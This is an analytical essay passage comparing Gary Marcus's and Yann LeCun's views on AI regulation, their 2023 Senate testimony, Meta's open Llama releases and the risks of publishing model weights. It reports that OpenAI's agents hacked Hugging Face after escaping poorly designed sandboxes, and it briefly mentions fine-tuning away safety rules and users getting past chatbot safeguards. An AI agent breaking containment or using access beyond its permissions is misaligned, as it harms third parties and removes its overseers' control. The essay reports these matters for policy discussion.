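# Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun on AI regulation, open models and California's SB 1047

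## Two critics of language models who disagreed about regulation

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a computer scientist, are prominent critics of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2023 and 2024 both said these systems were far from human-level intelligence, but they gave lawmakers opposite advice. Marcus wanted governments and independent scientists to have a say before companies released powerful systems widely. LeCun thought AI would be safer and more useful if companies developed it in the open. Their disagreement came up at two Senate hearings and in the debates over Meta's release of its Llama models and SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

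In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, a newsletter post of November 2023, Marcus commented on an argument on X among LeCun, his fellow AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Ng, and the physicist Max Tegmark. They disagreed about whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, gives a system any understanding, and about how governments should regulate AI. On understanding, Marcus sided with LeCun, though he plainly disliked doing so. He wrote that Hinton, who thought the systems did understand, had no real argument, "just an intuition". On regulation and risk, he wrote that LeCun lacked a plausible argument and had "just a hope that everything turn out alright".

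Marcus gave no reasons for that second verdict. The European Union was about to settle its rules for generative AI, and he wrote the post partly to get readers to lobby anyone they knew in government there. But the post shows that he and LeCun agreed about what language models could do while disagreeing about what to do with them.

### Careers and interests

Marcus came to AI from psychology. He wrote his first AI program, a Latin-to-English translator, while at school. He then spent years researching how children think and later started a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, the Taipei Times reported in June 2023. By then he was an emeritus professor at New York University (NYU) with a newsletter, a podcast and a growing public role as a critic of the AI industry. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* came out in 2024.

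LeCun helped build the field that Marcus criticises. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) describes his work at AT&T Bell Labs from 1988 on convolutional networks, an image-recognition method that driver-assistance systems and medical scanners now rely on. He has been a professor at NYU since 2003. He joined Meta, then called Facebook, in 2013 to create its AI research division, and became the company's chief AI scientist in 2018. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

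Both men had a stake in the regulation debate. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its models away and stood to gain from rules that let it continue. He told the Senate that his job did not involve developing products or policies, though it did include advising Meta on AI strategy. Marcus did not work for an AI company, but his books and newsletter depended on an audience for criticism of the industry. When TechCrunch asked him in May 2023 whether he would like a role in the AI agency he was proposing, he said he was interested.

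LeCun has since left Meta and is now executive chairman of his own company, AMI Labs, which is building "world models", systems that learn how an environment behaves so that they can predict what will happen next. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that LeCun says he made the move because he considers language models a dead end. His company gives him a commercial interest in that being true. Marcus still writes his newsletter, where he called for a public boycott of generative AI in September 2026.

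### The basic terms

A large language model (LLM) is a system that learns to predict text or, as LeCun told the Senate, "to fill in the blanks". During training, a computer shows the model a passage with a piece missing, compares the model's guess with the real text, and adjusts the model slightly to make the right answer more likely next time. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can also answer questions and write essays and computer code.

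Training adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, usually by fine-tuning. This is a further, much cheaper round of training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions or ignoring the developer's safety rules. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the internet. Others publish the weights, and their models are called open-weight. People often call these models "open source", as LeCun did in the Senate, although the developer may keep the training data and code private.

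Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most definitions describe a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Marcus uses the term freely, while LeCun tends to speak of "human-level" AI. With either term, people can disagree about whether a machine has to cope with the physical world to qualify.

### What they agreed on

The two were once friends. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, a half-joking history of their feud written after the release of ChatGPT, Marcus recalls that LeCun used to call him his favourite critic. In 2017 they debated publicly at NYU, with the philosopher David Chalmers moderating. Marcus opened with a list of points they agreed on. He had sent LeCun the list earlier that day, and LeCun had quickly accepted it.

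Marcus says the friendship ended on 2 January 2018, when he published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* and LeCun dismissed it as "mostly wrong". Relations got worse in November 2022, when Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days of controversy. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and LeCun began to say publicly that LLMs had serious limits. Marcus reprinted some of LeCun's answers to questions on Twitter and said he could have written nearly all of them himself. He listed four points they now agreed on: the weaknesses of LLMs, the hype around them, the limits of scaling (improving models by making them bigger and training them on more data) and the need for better ways of handling intuitive physics.

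That is one man's version of a shared position, written to tease the other. LeCun's Senate testimony of September 2023 supports the part about LLMs. He admitted that "people in the field, including me" had been surprised by how well the models worked, but said they had "limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". No robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, he said, though a child easily learns to do so. He added that fluent language made the models look cleverer than they were. Marcus had told TechCrunch much the same four months earlier, expressing "skepticism about whether current AI is anything like artificial general intelligence".

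Their technical disagreement was about how to overcome the limits of language models. Marcus wanted to combine neural networks with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules as a calculator or a proof checker does, and he thought a machine would need a lot of built-in structure. LeCun wanted to stay with neural networks and have them learn how the world works from video and other sensory data.

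Neither Marcus nor LeCun treated human extinction as the pressing problem. Marcus signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, but two months later he did not sign the one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now," he told the Taipei Times, explaining that the scenarios were not concrete enough. LeCun's written testimony does not mention extinction. The misuses he named were phishing scams and misinformation.

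Three years later, both still hold this view. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Marcus (2026) writes in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that he does not worry much about it either, because humans are too resilient and too widely spread. He still accuses the leading laboratories of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous".

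### The shared doubts in late 2026

The claim that LLMs reason poorly has held up badly. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026), in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a central conjecture of theoretical computer science. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis for a general audience. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which a list of conditions each link three true-or-false variables, and the task is to determine whether any combination of values satisfies them all. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations. Good algorithms avoid trying every one, but the hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case must still grow exponentially. More exactly, it held that for some constant *c* above zero, no algorithm could beat 2 to the power *cn*. In Anthropic's algorithm the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed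 fraction of *n*, so no such constant exists.

An internal Claude research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. It wrote 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to do so. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model at OpenAI reached a similar result independently. The best of these systems may still have other weaknesses, but "limited abilities to reason" no longer describes them.

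Marcus has had to respond to several results of this kind. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls this "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He mainly argues that Alpöge guided the work for months, which a general intelligence would not have needed, and that the proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built up over years. Business, biology and robotics have nothing comparable, so he expects little of the success to carry over to them. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997.

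The argument from human guidance is sound for the Riemann proof but fails for 3-SAT, where the model had found the decisive idea alone five weeks before. The argument from checkability is stronger, because a machine can tell whether a proof is valid, but no proof checker can assess a contract negotiation. Even so, this doubt differs from the one of 2023, because anyone who raises it accepts that the models can reason at the highest level in one field and questions how far the ability extends.

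Claims about scaling are harder to assess because developers have changed how they train models as well as making them larger, and outsiders seldom learn how much each change contributed. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had released a large batch of mathematical results without disclosing the system's architecture, training or failure rate. He wrote that, on that evidence, the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or merely a clever use of Lean with no generality. Leaving the first possibility open was a concession, since he had spent years denying that the field was taking the right approach. He has conceded less on reliability. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, maintains that LLMs remain poor at following instructions and that companies are not earning back what they spend on them. The only error he admits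 there is having expected high stock market valuations to collapse sooner.

LeCun has changed his position less. His latest statement is that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, according to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese report of 30 November on an interview clip. He supports this by comparing how much data LLMs and children take in. A typical LLM learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all publicly available text. At about three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers about two megabytes a second, or roughly 115 terabytes in that time. LeCun rounds both figures to 100, so by his estimate the child has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the LLM has from text.

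The sums are right, but they count bytes, and a byte of video carries less new information than a byte of text because most of what the eye receives in one second repeats the second before. The leading laboratories also no longer train on text alone; their models learn from images and from trial and error on set tasks. LeCun has some experimental support for his alternative, world models. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports on a study that LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted on 29 October, in which a small model with well-chosen data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. The result is evidence for world models as a method, but it does not establish a limit on what LLMs can do.

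In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no patience left for this sort of discussion. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say of each new achievement that nobody ever doubted it was possible, then name a harder one. The charge fits LeCun only loosely, because he has judged AI by physical competence all along, using a dishwasher as his example in 2023 and a toddler's eyesight in 2026. It fits Marcus better, although he said in 2023 that the AI of the day was not AGI and says the same of AI now. What would change his mind is a much more pressing question than it was then.

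### Opposite advice from the same premise

Marcus and LeCun both believed that the language models of 2023 were limited, but this did not make it obvious what a government should do about them. Marcus thought the limits themselves made the models dangerous. A system that invents facts can do harm without being intelligent if enough people use it, and he gave TechCrunch the example of a law professor whom a chatbot had falsely accused of sexual harassment. He also feared deliberate misinformation, and he worried that models whose training data the public could not inspect would subtly shape political opinion. LeCun recognized the same limits but regarded the models as one more technology that people would use "for good and bad ends". He argued that their flaws would be found soonest if many outsiders could examine them. Views about AGI do not settle the main question between them, which is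 whether a weak but popular system needs a regulator's attention before release or can safely be fixed afterwards.

Marcus and LeCun seldom argued with each other about regulation. Marcus told TechCrunch that he had sought another debate since 2017 and that LeCun "won't do it". He also said that LeCun saw "no possible harm" in LLMs, which is hard to reconcile with what LeCun told the Senate that September about scams and misinformation. In November 2023, LeCun quarrelled over regulation with Hinton and Tegmark, and Marcus judged the dispute as an onlooker.

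In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents. Marcus told PBS News in *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026) that the industry could not be left to police itself, and in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026) he wants companies to face both lawsuits and regulation. LeCun's diagnosis is compatible with Marcus's position, because if bad engineering caused the break-in, a regulator could demand better engineering. But the two men again made their cases separately, this time to different interviewers. In 2023 they had addressed different US Senate committees, four months apart.

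## What each man told the Senate in 2023

Marcus testified on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He appeared alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software had read in his voice. LeCun testified on 19 September before the Select Committee on Intelligence, where senators also asked about China and about what hostile governments could do with American models.

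### Marcus's case for review before release

In the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Marcus warned of "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before". He expected outsiders to use them to sway elections and insiders to manipulate markets. He said chatbots would also shape people's opinions without their noticing, in directions influenced by whoever chose the training data. He attributed other harms to unreliability. One language model seemed to have contributed to a person's suicide. Its replies included a question about why the person had not done it earlier, and no referral to human help. Another model gave a user posing as a 13-year-old girl advice on deceiving her parents about going away with a 31-year-old man.

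Marcus told the senators that AGI was not close and suggested fifty years as a rough guess. He worried about weak technology in the hands of companies in a hurry, whose plan, he said, boiled down to "Trust us". He refused to trust them because of OpenAI's history. The company had begun with a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and seven years later it was "largely beholden to Microsoft". In *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) added that he thought Altman was at least partly sincere in asking for regulation, but that this made no difference. As he understood it, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models and could race ahead whatever Altman felt.

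Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine systems before companies released them widely. He also suggested an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. When Senator Richard Durbin asked how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly, Marcus answered that this was "probably over my pay grade". But he said companies might accept such an authority because large models are expensive to train and no company would want to train a different one for each of 190 countries.

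Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules in plain English. Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for medicines. If a product was going to reach 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also proposed an agency that would monitor products after release and could order recalls. His third proposal was public money for research into more trustworthy AI.

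Altman also told the subcommittee that he wanted a licensing agency, but he and Marcus would have licensed different things. Altman wanted to license future systems above some threshold of capability, and he said the requirement was not meant for what the models of 2023 could do. Marcus cared about how many people a system would reach, so his rule, unlike Altman's, would have covered ChatGPT. Montgomery wanted no new agency. IBM held that government should regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, which was much closer to what LeCun would say in September.

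### How his regime would have worked

Marcus detailed his proposals in *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023), the written answers he sent to the committee on 13 June. He proposed a national AI agency to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps in the law. A company planning a large deployment would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its purpose, and outside experts would judge it. Small research releases would need little more than "simple registration". He also wanted licences, audits after release, disclosure of training data and a new liability framework.

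Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It only has to register the system to let 300 university researchers try it. A year later, it wants to offer the chatbot nationwide, so it must submit a safety case. This might argue that the chatbot almost never misstates a dose, directs anyone who mentions suicide to a human, and has benefits that outweigh its remaining errors. The outside experts can ask for more data or further safeguards. If they are satisfied, the start-up gets its licence and launches.

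The chatbot's output must carry a watermark, a hidden signal identifying the system that produced it, so that injured people can trace the harm to its source. Independent auditors keep checking for bias and bad medical advice, and the agency can recall the product. If scammers use the chatbot to mass-produce ads for fake cures, the start-up may be held responsible for that too, since Marcus wanted companies' responsibility to include harm they cause indirectly.

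Marcus never said how large a "large-scale" deployment was; the 100 million was only an illustration. He also used "licence" in two senses. At the hearing, it meant permission that a company earned with its safety case. In his written replies, he wanted a licence for every deployed generative system so that harms could be tracked, which is hard to reconcile with requiring only registration for small releases.

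The comparison with medicines has limits too. A drug trial tests one substance against one illness, and the drug stays the same after approval. People ask a chatbot about anything, and its developer may change it every few weeks, so the agency would have to choose which uses to test and how big an update would require a new review. A regulator could work on these problems, and Marcus did not claim to have solved them. He said he was no expert on the structure of agencies and offered the FDA's organisation chart as "a departure point for discussion".

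### LeCun's case for standards

LeCun told the Intelligence Committee, as he often said that year, that AI was still far from human intelligence. He later added that LLMs could not plan and were too unreliable for defence work. He still saw a role for government. In his written testimony, he called the White House's voluntary commitments, safety promises made by Meta and other AI companies, "a critical step". He also said that Meta would welcome working with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. He wanted governments, "especially democracies", to agree on common standards. He did not say whether any of these should be legally binding.

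The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows Senator Ron Wyden asking whether Meta could support his bill to make companies test their AI for harmful bias. LeCun replied that the bill's basic principles matched his own thinking and Meta's, but that he did not know the details. He gave Senator Mike Rounds much the same answer about the European Union's draft AI law. The chairman, Mark Warner, asked whether the public should trust companies alone to weigh the risks of their products. LeCun answered, "That's why we have regulations," and named driver-assistance systems and medical image analysis as regulated products.

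Warner pointed out that Congress had done nothing about social media. LeCun conceded that social networks had had side effects nobody predicted, perhaps through "some level of naiveté", but said companies had since found countermeasures, many of which relied on AI. Warner was not persuaded. He had the impression that LeCun might accept some clearance in advance but mostly wanted to leave the decision to the companies. The other two witnesses, Benjamin Jensen and Jeffrey Ding, wanted outside checks, and Jensen proposed something like an FDA for AI.

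Senator Angus King asked LeCun whether companies could watermark AI-generated images. LeCun said they could watermark images, audio and video if the whole industry adopted one standard, but that text was much harder. Researchers had tried to hide a signal in the frequency of different words, with results that were "very far from perfect", so he would hold the person who posted the text responsible. Neither LeCun nor the senators connected this to Marcus's plan to trace harm through watermarks, but if LeCun was right, the plan was weakest for chatbots, the products that worried Marcus most.

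### Research and products

LeCun thought governments could regulate AI products and should leave research alone, though people often remember him as an opponent of all AI regulation. He already held this view in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when he told the news agency AFP that he was generally in favour of "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021).

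After ChatGPT's release, LeCun distinguished more forcefully between regulating research and regulating products. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, he said in a conversation with Andrew Ng that it smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism" (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). In October he told the Financial Times that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". A month later, Benzinga reported, he wrote that regulating it, "as opposed to products", would mean unacceptable policing of what people did with their computers. He told WIRED that companies using AI in industries such as pharmaceuticals would have to follow the strict rules already in force there, according to TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one*.

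LeCun's position was closer to Marcus's written replies than the two men's reputations suggest. Marcus also wanted to leave small research projects almost alone, and the safety review he proposed applied to mass deployment, which LeCun could have classed as a product. They did disagree over the letter calling for a pause in training, which Marcus had signed, because a pause would have restricted research.

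They also differed over general-purpose models. LeCun's examples of proper regulation were products with a single job, where an existing agency already knows what failure looks like, but a general chatbot has many jobs. At the May hearing, Senator Mazie Hirono asked Montgomery how a rule about uses would tell apart a person asking for a joke and one asking the same tool for material to commit election fraud. One possible answer is to punish the fraud and leave the tool alone. That works when the police can find the fraudster, but it helps less when the chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone who asked in good faith. LeCun's scheme has no obvious regulator for that case, a gap Marcus meant his agency to fill.

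### What each argument needs besides the premise

Marcus argued that AI systems needed outside checks because they were unreliable. His argument assumes that companies were releasing unreliable systems widely, which they plainly were, and that their commercial interests made them poor judges of the risk. OpenAI's changed relationship with money is fair evidence for the second assumption, though one company's history cannot prove it for the whole industry. His weakest assumption is that reviewers can find the important harms before release. Marcus told the Senate that nobody knew how to build a system that understood harm "in the full breadth of its meaning", and he wrote that he saw no immediate way to guarantee that chatbots were safe for teenagers. It is hard to see what a company could honestly promise in a safety case for such a product.

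The best objection from LeCun's side is that many faults appear only when large numbers of people use a system. Altman made this argument in May, saying that OpenAI released models while they were still weak so that people could discover their limits. Even Warner, who wanted more oversight, doubted that testing could have revealed in advance what Facebook would do to its users' mental health. The audits and recall power that Marcus proposed partly answer this objection, because they would catch some of what the first review missed. But if audits and recalls can deal with most faults, the case for delaying a product's release is weaker, except where the harm would be irreversible.

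LeCun argued that research should be left free because AI was still far from human ability. He told the Financial Times that regulating leading models was like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented the jet. His argument depends on the assumptions that the dangers serious enough to justify controls on research will come from much more capable systems, that those systems will arrive gradually, and that their builders will make them safe on the way. He told TIME in January 2024 that adding power and guardrails together would be "a long, arduous process." Fortune (2023) reported that he had said in June 2023 that if a system turned out to be unsafe, people would simply not build it.

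Gizmodo objected at the time that AI was already causing disruption without being clever. This counts against the view that weak AI needs no rules, but only partly against LeCun, who accepted rules for products. His assumption about builders is easier to challenge. By his own account, social media companies did not foresee what their products would do, and the only reasons he gave the committee to expect better from AI companies were their greater experience and their use of AI as a defence.

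The history of aviation also supports LeCun's argument less than he supposed. In 1926, thirteen years before the first jet flew, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, under which the Commerce Department licensed pilots and certified aircraft as fit to fly. The law left engine research unregulated, as LeCun would have wanted, but manufacturers could no longer decide for themselves when an aircraft was ready for passengers.

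LeCun's argument has aged worse than Marcus's because it depends more on the premise they shared. He told TIME it was untrue that LLMs were going to be so dangerous that they needed regulating, then added that "future systems are a different story". By late 2026, AI systems can prove famous theorems, and OpenAI's agents have hacked Hugging Face. LeCun may well be right that the hack was preventable, but OpenAI did not prevent it. Marcus's argument began with unreliability, but it still applies to stronger models, because outsiders have at least as much reason to review a capable system before release if its owner cannot control it. Neither point shows that an approval agency would review systems well.

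### Marcus's warning about covert persuasion

Marcus told the Senate that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions, potentially exceeding what social media can do". His evidence in 2023 was thin, consisting of a Wall Street Journal article and an unpublished paper, which found that interacting with an opinionated language model changed users' views. He thought the influence might be unintentional, since a model could pick up a slant from its training data.

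Altman shared the worry and said the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns. But he expected people to adapt, as they had learned to be wary of photographs after Photoshop appeared. That comparison applies less well to hidden influence, because people grow wary only of what they suspect. LeCun told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the main problem with misinformation was its spread, not its creation. This applies to false posts on social media, which a platform can find and take down. But a private conversation with a chatbot can have an effect without spreading, so no platform can catch it.

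Marcus proposed making companies disclose their training data and letting scientists analyse the political influence of their systems. Disclosure could show researchers where to look for a slant, but to measure how much it influences people, they would have to follow users over time and compare them with people who had not used the chatbot. Disclosure would also do little for people who know they are hearing an argument and find it convincing.

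### Federal law in late 2026

Congress has enacted very little of what Marcus asked for, though state legislatures have gone further. There is no national AI agency, and no federal law requires developers of general-purpose chatbots to obtain a licence or pass a safety review before release, or to undergo independent audits afterwards. Nor does federal law give anyone a general power to recall these chatbots. People who are harmed can sue under ordinary law, but Congress has not written the new liability framework that Marcus and Altman both said was necessary. Federal agencies do regulate some specific uses, and the FDA reviews medical software much as LeCun described. Federal law is broadly closer to LeCun's advice than to Marcus's, but at least as much because Congress has failed to agree on anything else as because it followed that advice.

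Marcus still wants federal regulation, as well as lawsuits. In January 2026, LeCun urged the industry, in an interview with The New York Times, to move away from language models and towards systems that better understand the physical world (NYU, 2026). Neither that advice nor his criticism of the sandboxes after the Hugging Face break-in includes a request for Congress to act.

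## Meta's Llama releases and the dispute over open models

In May 2023, Marcus proposed to the Senate an agency that could recall AI products. His proposal relied on companies still controlling their models after launch, but Meta had already lost control of LLaMA when its weights leaked online that March.

### How Llama became public

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA (later written Llama), a family of language models in four sizes, with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It gave them only to researchers it approved case by case. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan the next month, and copies soon spread across the internet. No language model this powerful had been open to the public before, and on standard tests it matched or beat much larger systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta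 said some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it defended its strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up in "the worst place of all", because honest outsiders still needed its permission while malicious ones could take the leaked copy.

Marcus told TechCrunch that May that releasing Llama had been "a little bit careless". As far as he knew, Meta had consulted nobody. But he thought the right answer would probably allow "a fair degree of open source", with some limits on what people could do with the models and how they could deploy them.

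In July Meta went further and released Llama 2 for free for research and commercial use, under a policy that forbade using it for crime or warfare. Meta said third parties had tested the model by attacking it (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

Two months later Senator Martin Heinrich asked LeCun whether any developer's safety team could understand the risks well enough to decide that a system should be open. In reply, LeCun told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence how Meta had checked Llama 2. He said Meta had filtered the most toxic material out of the training data, and a group separate from the model's builders had spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous output. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference had tried too. Meta had fine-tuned the model to correct its faults and now paid a bounty to people who reported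 new ones.

He said Meta had vetted the people who could download the first Llama, but he did not mention the leak. DEF CON took place in August, about three weeks after Meta had published Llama 2, so the hackers' findings could not have affected the decision to publish it. Testing did take place before the release, but Meta alone decided whether the results were good enough.

### Why a release is permanent

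A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on computers it controls, so it can refuse a request, ban a user, correct a fault for everyone overnight or withdraw the model. Princeton Engineering (2024) gives the example of a Microsoft image generator that people used to make nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, a problem Microsoft quickly fixed. The developer of an open model cannot fix the copies users already have, and malicious users can remove the safeguards from theirs. The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch.

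This limits what a bug bounty can do. LeCun told the senators that feedback from outsiders was making Meta's systems safer. It did so for versions Meta had yet to release, but it didn't fix the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

The permanence of a release also protects users. Once they have downloaded a model, nobody can cut them off from it, raise its price or change its behaviour without their knowledge. LeCun's political argument for open models depends on this protection.

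### LeCun's case for open models

LeCun asked the senators to think of the models released so far as basic infrastructure. He said a general model is not very useful until someone adapts it to a particular job. The software that runs the internet had started out as commercial, he argued, but open platforms had won because they were safer and easier to customise. In his written testimony, he gave the operating system Linux and the web server Apache as examples. He expected AI to develop in the same way, with an open foundation and commercial products on top, some of them closed.

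He also argued that an open community would find and repair weaknesses faster than one company could. Warner, who doubted much of what LeCun said, granted that this argument had some merit, since users had got past ChatGPT's safeguards with very little effort. But the comparison with Linux is weaker here, because a programmer can find a mistake by reading Linux's source code, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. Having the weights still helps researchers a good deal, because they can study the model's inner workings and run tests that a company might not allow. The larger difference is that people who use a model to cause harm, unlike people who run a Linux server, do not want the corrected version.

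Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who testified beside LeCun, described a compromise in which companies could let outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training without releasing it publicly. This would provide many of the extra testers LeCun wanted, so his argument about testing supports wide outside access more than it supports public release.

LeCun's argument about power is better. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he was proposing, LeCun said the law should neither require openness nor regulate it "out of existence". He thought that in a decade or two, everyone would use an AI assistant to reach the whole digital world. These systems would become the store of all human knowledge, and he said, "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous." People everywhere would have to contribute to them, as they do to Wikipedia, or the systems would not know the world's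 languages and cultures. Wright (2024), in the generally hostile *Meta’s Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, called this "a pretty strong argument". It could justify open models even if they were somewhat riskier than closed ones. But LeCun also told the committee that only large companies could afford to train such models, which weakens the argument because the public would depend on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing them.

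LeCun said openness would keep the United States ahead, because Americans would improve the models faster than adversaries could copy them. Ding agreed that openness helped technology spread through an economy. He was less convinced that it suited the most powerful models, and pointed out that OpenAI could keep Chinese developers off ChatGPT because it controlled access. Meta could not do this with Llama 2. When Senator James Lankford raised Meta's links with the Chinese company Alibaba, LeCun confirmed that Alibaba was offering Llama 2 through its cloud service outside China.

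LeCun qualified his support for openness, writing that it "doesn't mean that every model can or should be open sourced". He did not say how to identify a model that should stay closed, and in practice he left the choice to the developer.

### Marcus's "nonzero chance"

In *Where we are right now on open source and potential AI risk*, a short post probably from early November 2023, Marcus wrote that nobody knew for sure that open AI models would have no serious consequences, such as bioweapons or mass misinformation. He objected that a giant company that was behind in the AI race, by which he clearly meant Meta, was pushing them anyway, apparently to raise its profile and without outside oversight. He saw "a nonzero chance" that the company had put everyone at massive risk, and found it "terrifying" that one company could make such a decision for all of humanity.

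Meta had used outside testers, but the complaint about oversight still holds because testers can report a fault but cannot stop a release. The "nonzero chance" argument is much weaker, since almost everything has some chance of causing harm. A closed model or a biology textbook might also help someone build a weapon. Holding a model back carries small chances of harm too, for instance if it would have helped to find a medicine. Marcus needed to say roughly how likely the disaster was, how bad it would be, and how much of the danger came from publishing the weights.

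That last quantity is the marginal risk, which is the harm people could do with the open model minus the harm they could do with existing tools. Researchers can measure part of it. They might ask two groups of volunteers to plan a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, giving one group web search and existing chatbots, and the other the new open model as well. Suppose 10 in 100 succeed in the first group. If 11 in 100 succeed in the second, the model has added little, but if 40 do, the result supports Marcus's argument. The researchers would have to test the model without its safeguards, because a malicious user would use it that way.

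Princeton Engineering judged in 2024 that open image and voice generators posed significant risk compared with closed ones. People had widely used models derived from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

Measuring an open model's marginal risk still leaves some doubt about releasing it. Each model joins the stock of existing tools, so ten releases could together add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little. The weights also stay public for years, while people keep finding better ways to use them. Marcus wanted the burden of proof to fall on the company, which would have to show in advance that the benefits outweighed the risks. LeCun pointed out to Heinrich that open language models had existed for three years and that "the harm has not materialized so far". That was fair evidence about the models of those three years,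 but weak evidence about stronger ones.

LeCun was also too quick to dismiss his critics. Wright quotes him as saying that people worried about AI risk only because they believed in a "hard take-off", in which a superintelligent system would doom humanity as soon as someone switched it on. Wright answered that many feared ordinary people with bad intentions might use AI to design a bioweapon or crash the financial system. Marcus is a counterexample to LeCun's claim, since he worried about open models even though he thought AGI was decades away.

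### Two fears of regulatory capture

Both men feared regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, but they expected it to take different forms. In June 2023 Marcus warned of rules that would "entrench the incumbents" and do too little for everyone else. He had been dismayed when Vice President Kamala Harris met technology executives and hardly anyone mentioned scientists. He proposed including independent scientists, ethicists and civil society groups in such discussions.

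LeCun thought the strict rules themselves were the danger. In October 2023 he accused Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "massive corporate lobbying", according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*. He told Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, three scientists who had warned about AI, that their "fear-mongering" was giving the lobbyists ammunition. His fear, which he wrote "keeps me up at night", was that a handful of American and Chinese companies would control what people read and learn if governments regulated open AI out of existence.

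LeCun had a point against Marcus's licensing plan, because a safety review costs money and a group that gives its model away may earn nothing from it to cover that cost. Marcus would have required only registration for small research releases, but putting weights online for anyone to download is hardly a small release. Independent scientists could make the review fairer, but it could still be expensive.

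But companies can also capture regulation by keeping it weak, and Meta stood to gain from weak rules. The Decoder suggested that Meta might want Llama to become what Google's Android is for phones, a free system that other companies build on while its owner sells services. It also described LeCun's views as his own, reasoning that he could have worked almost anywhere. He has kept those views since leaving Meta, which supports that judgement.

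### The European Union's compromise

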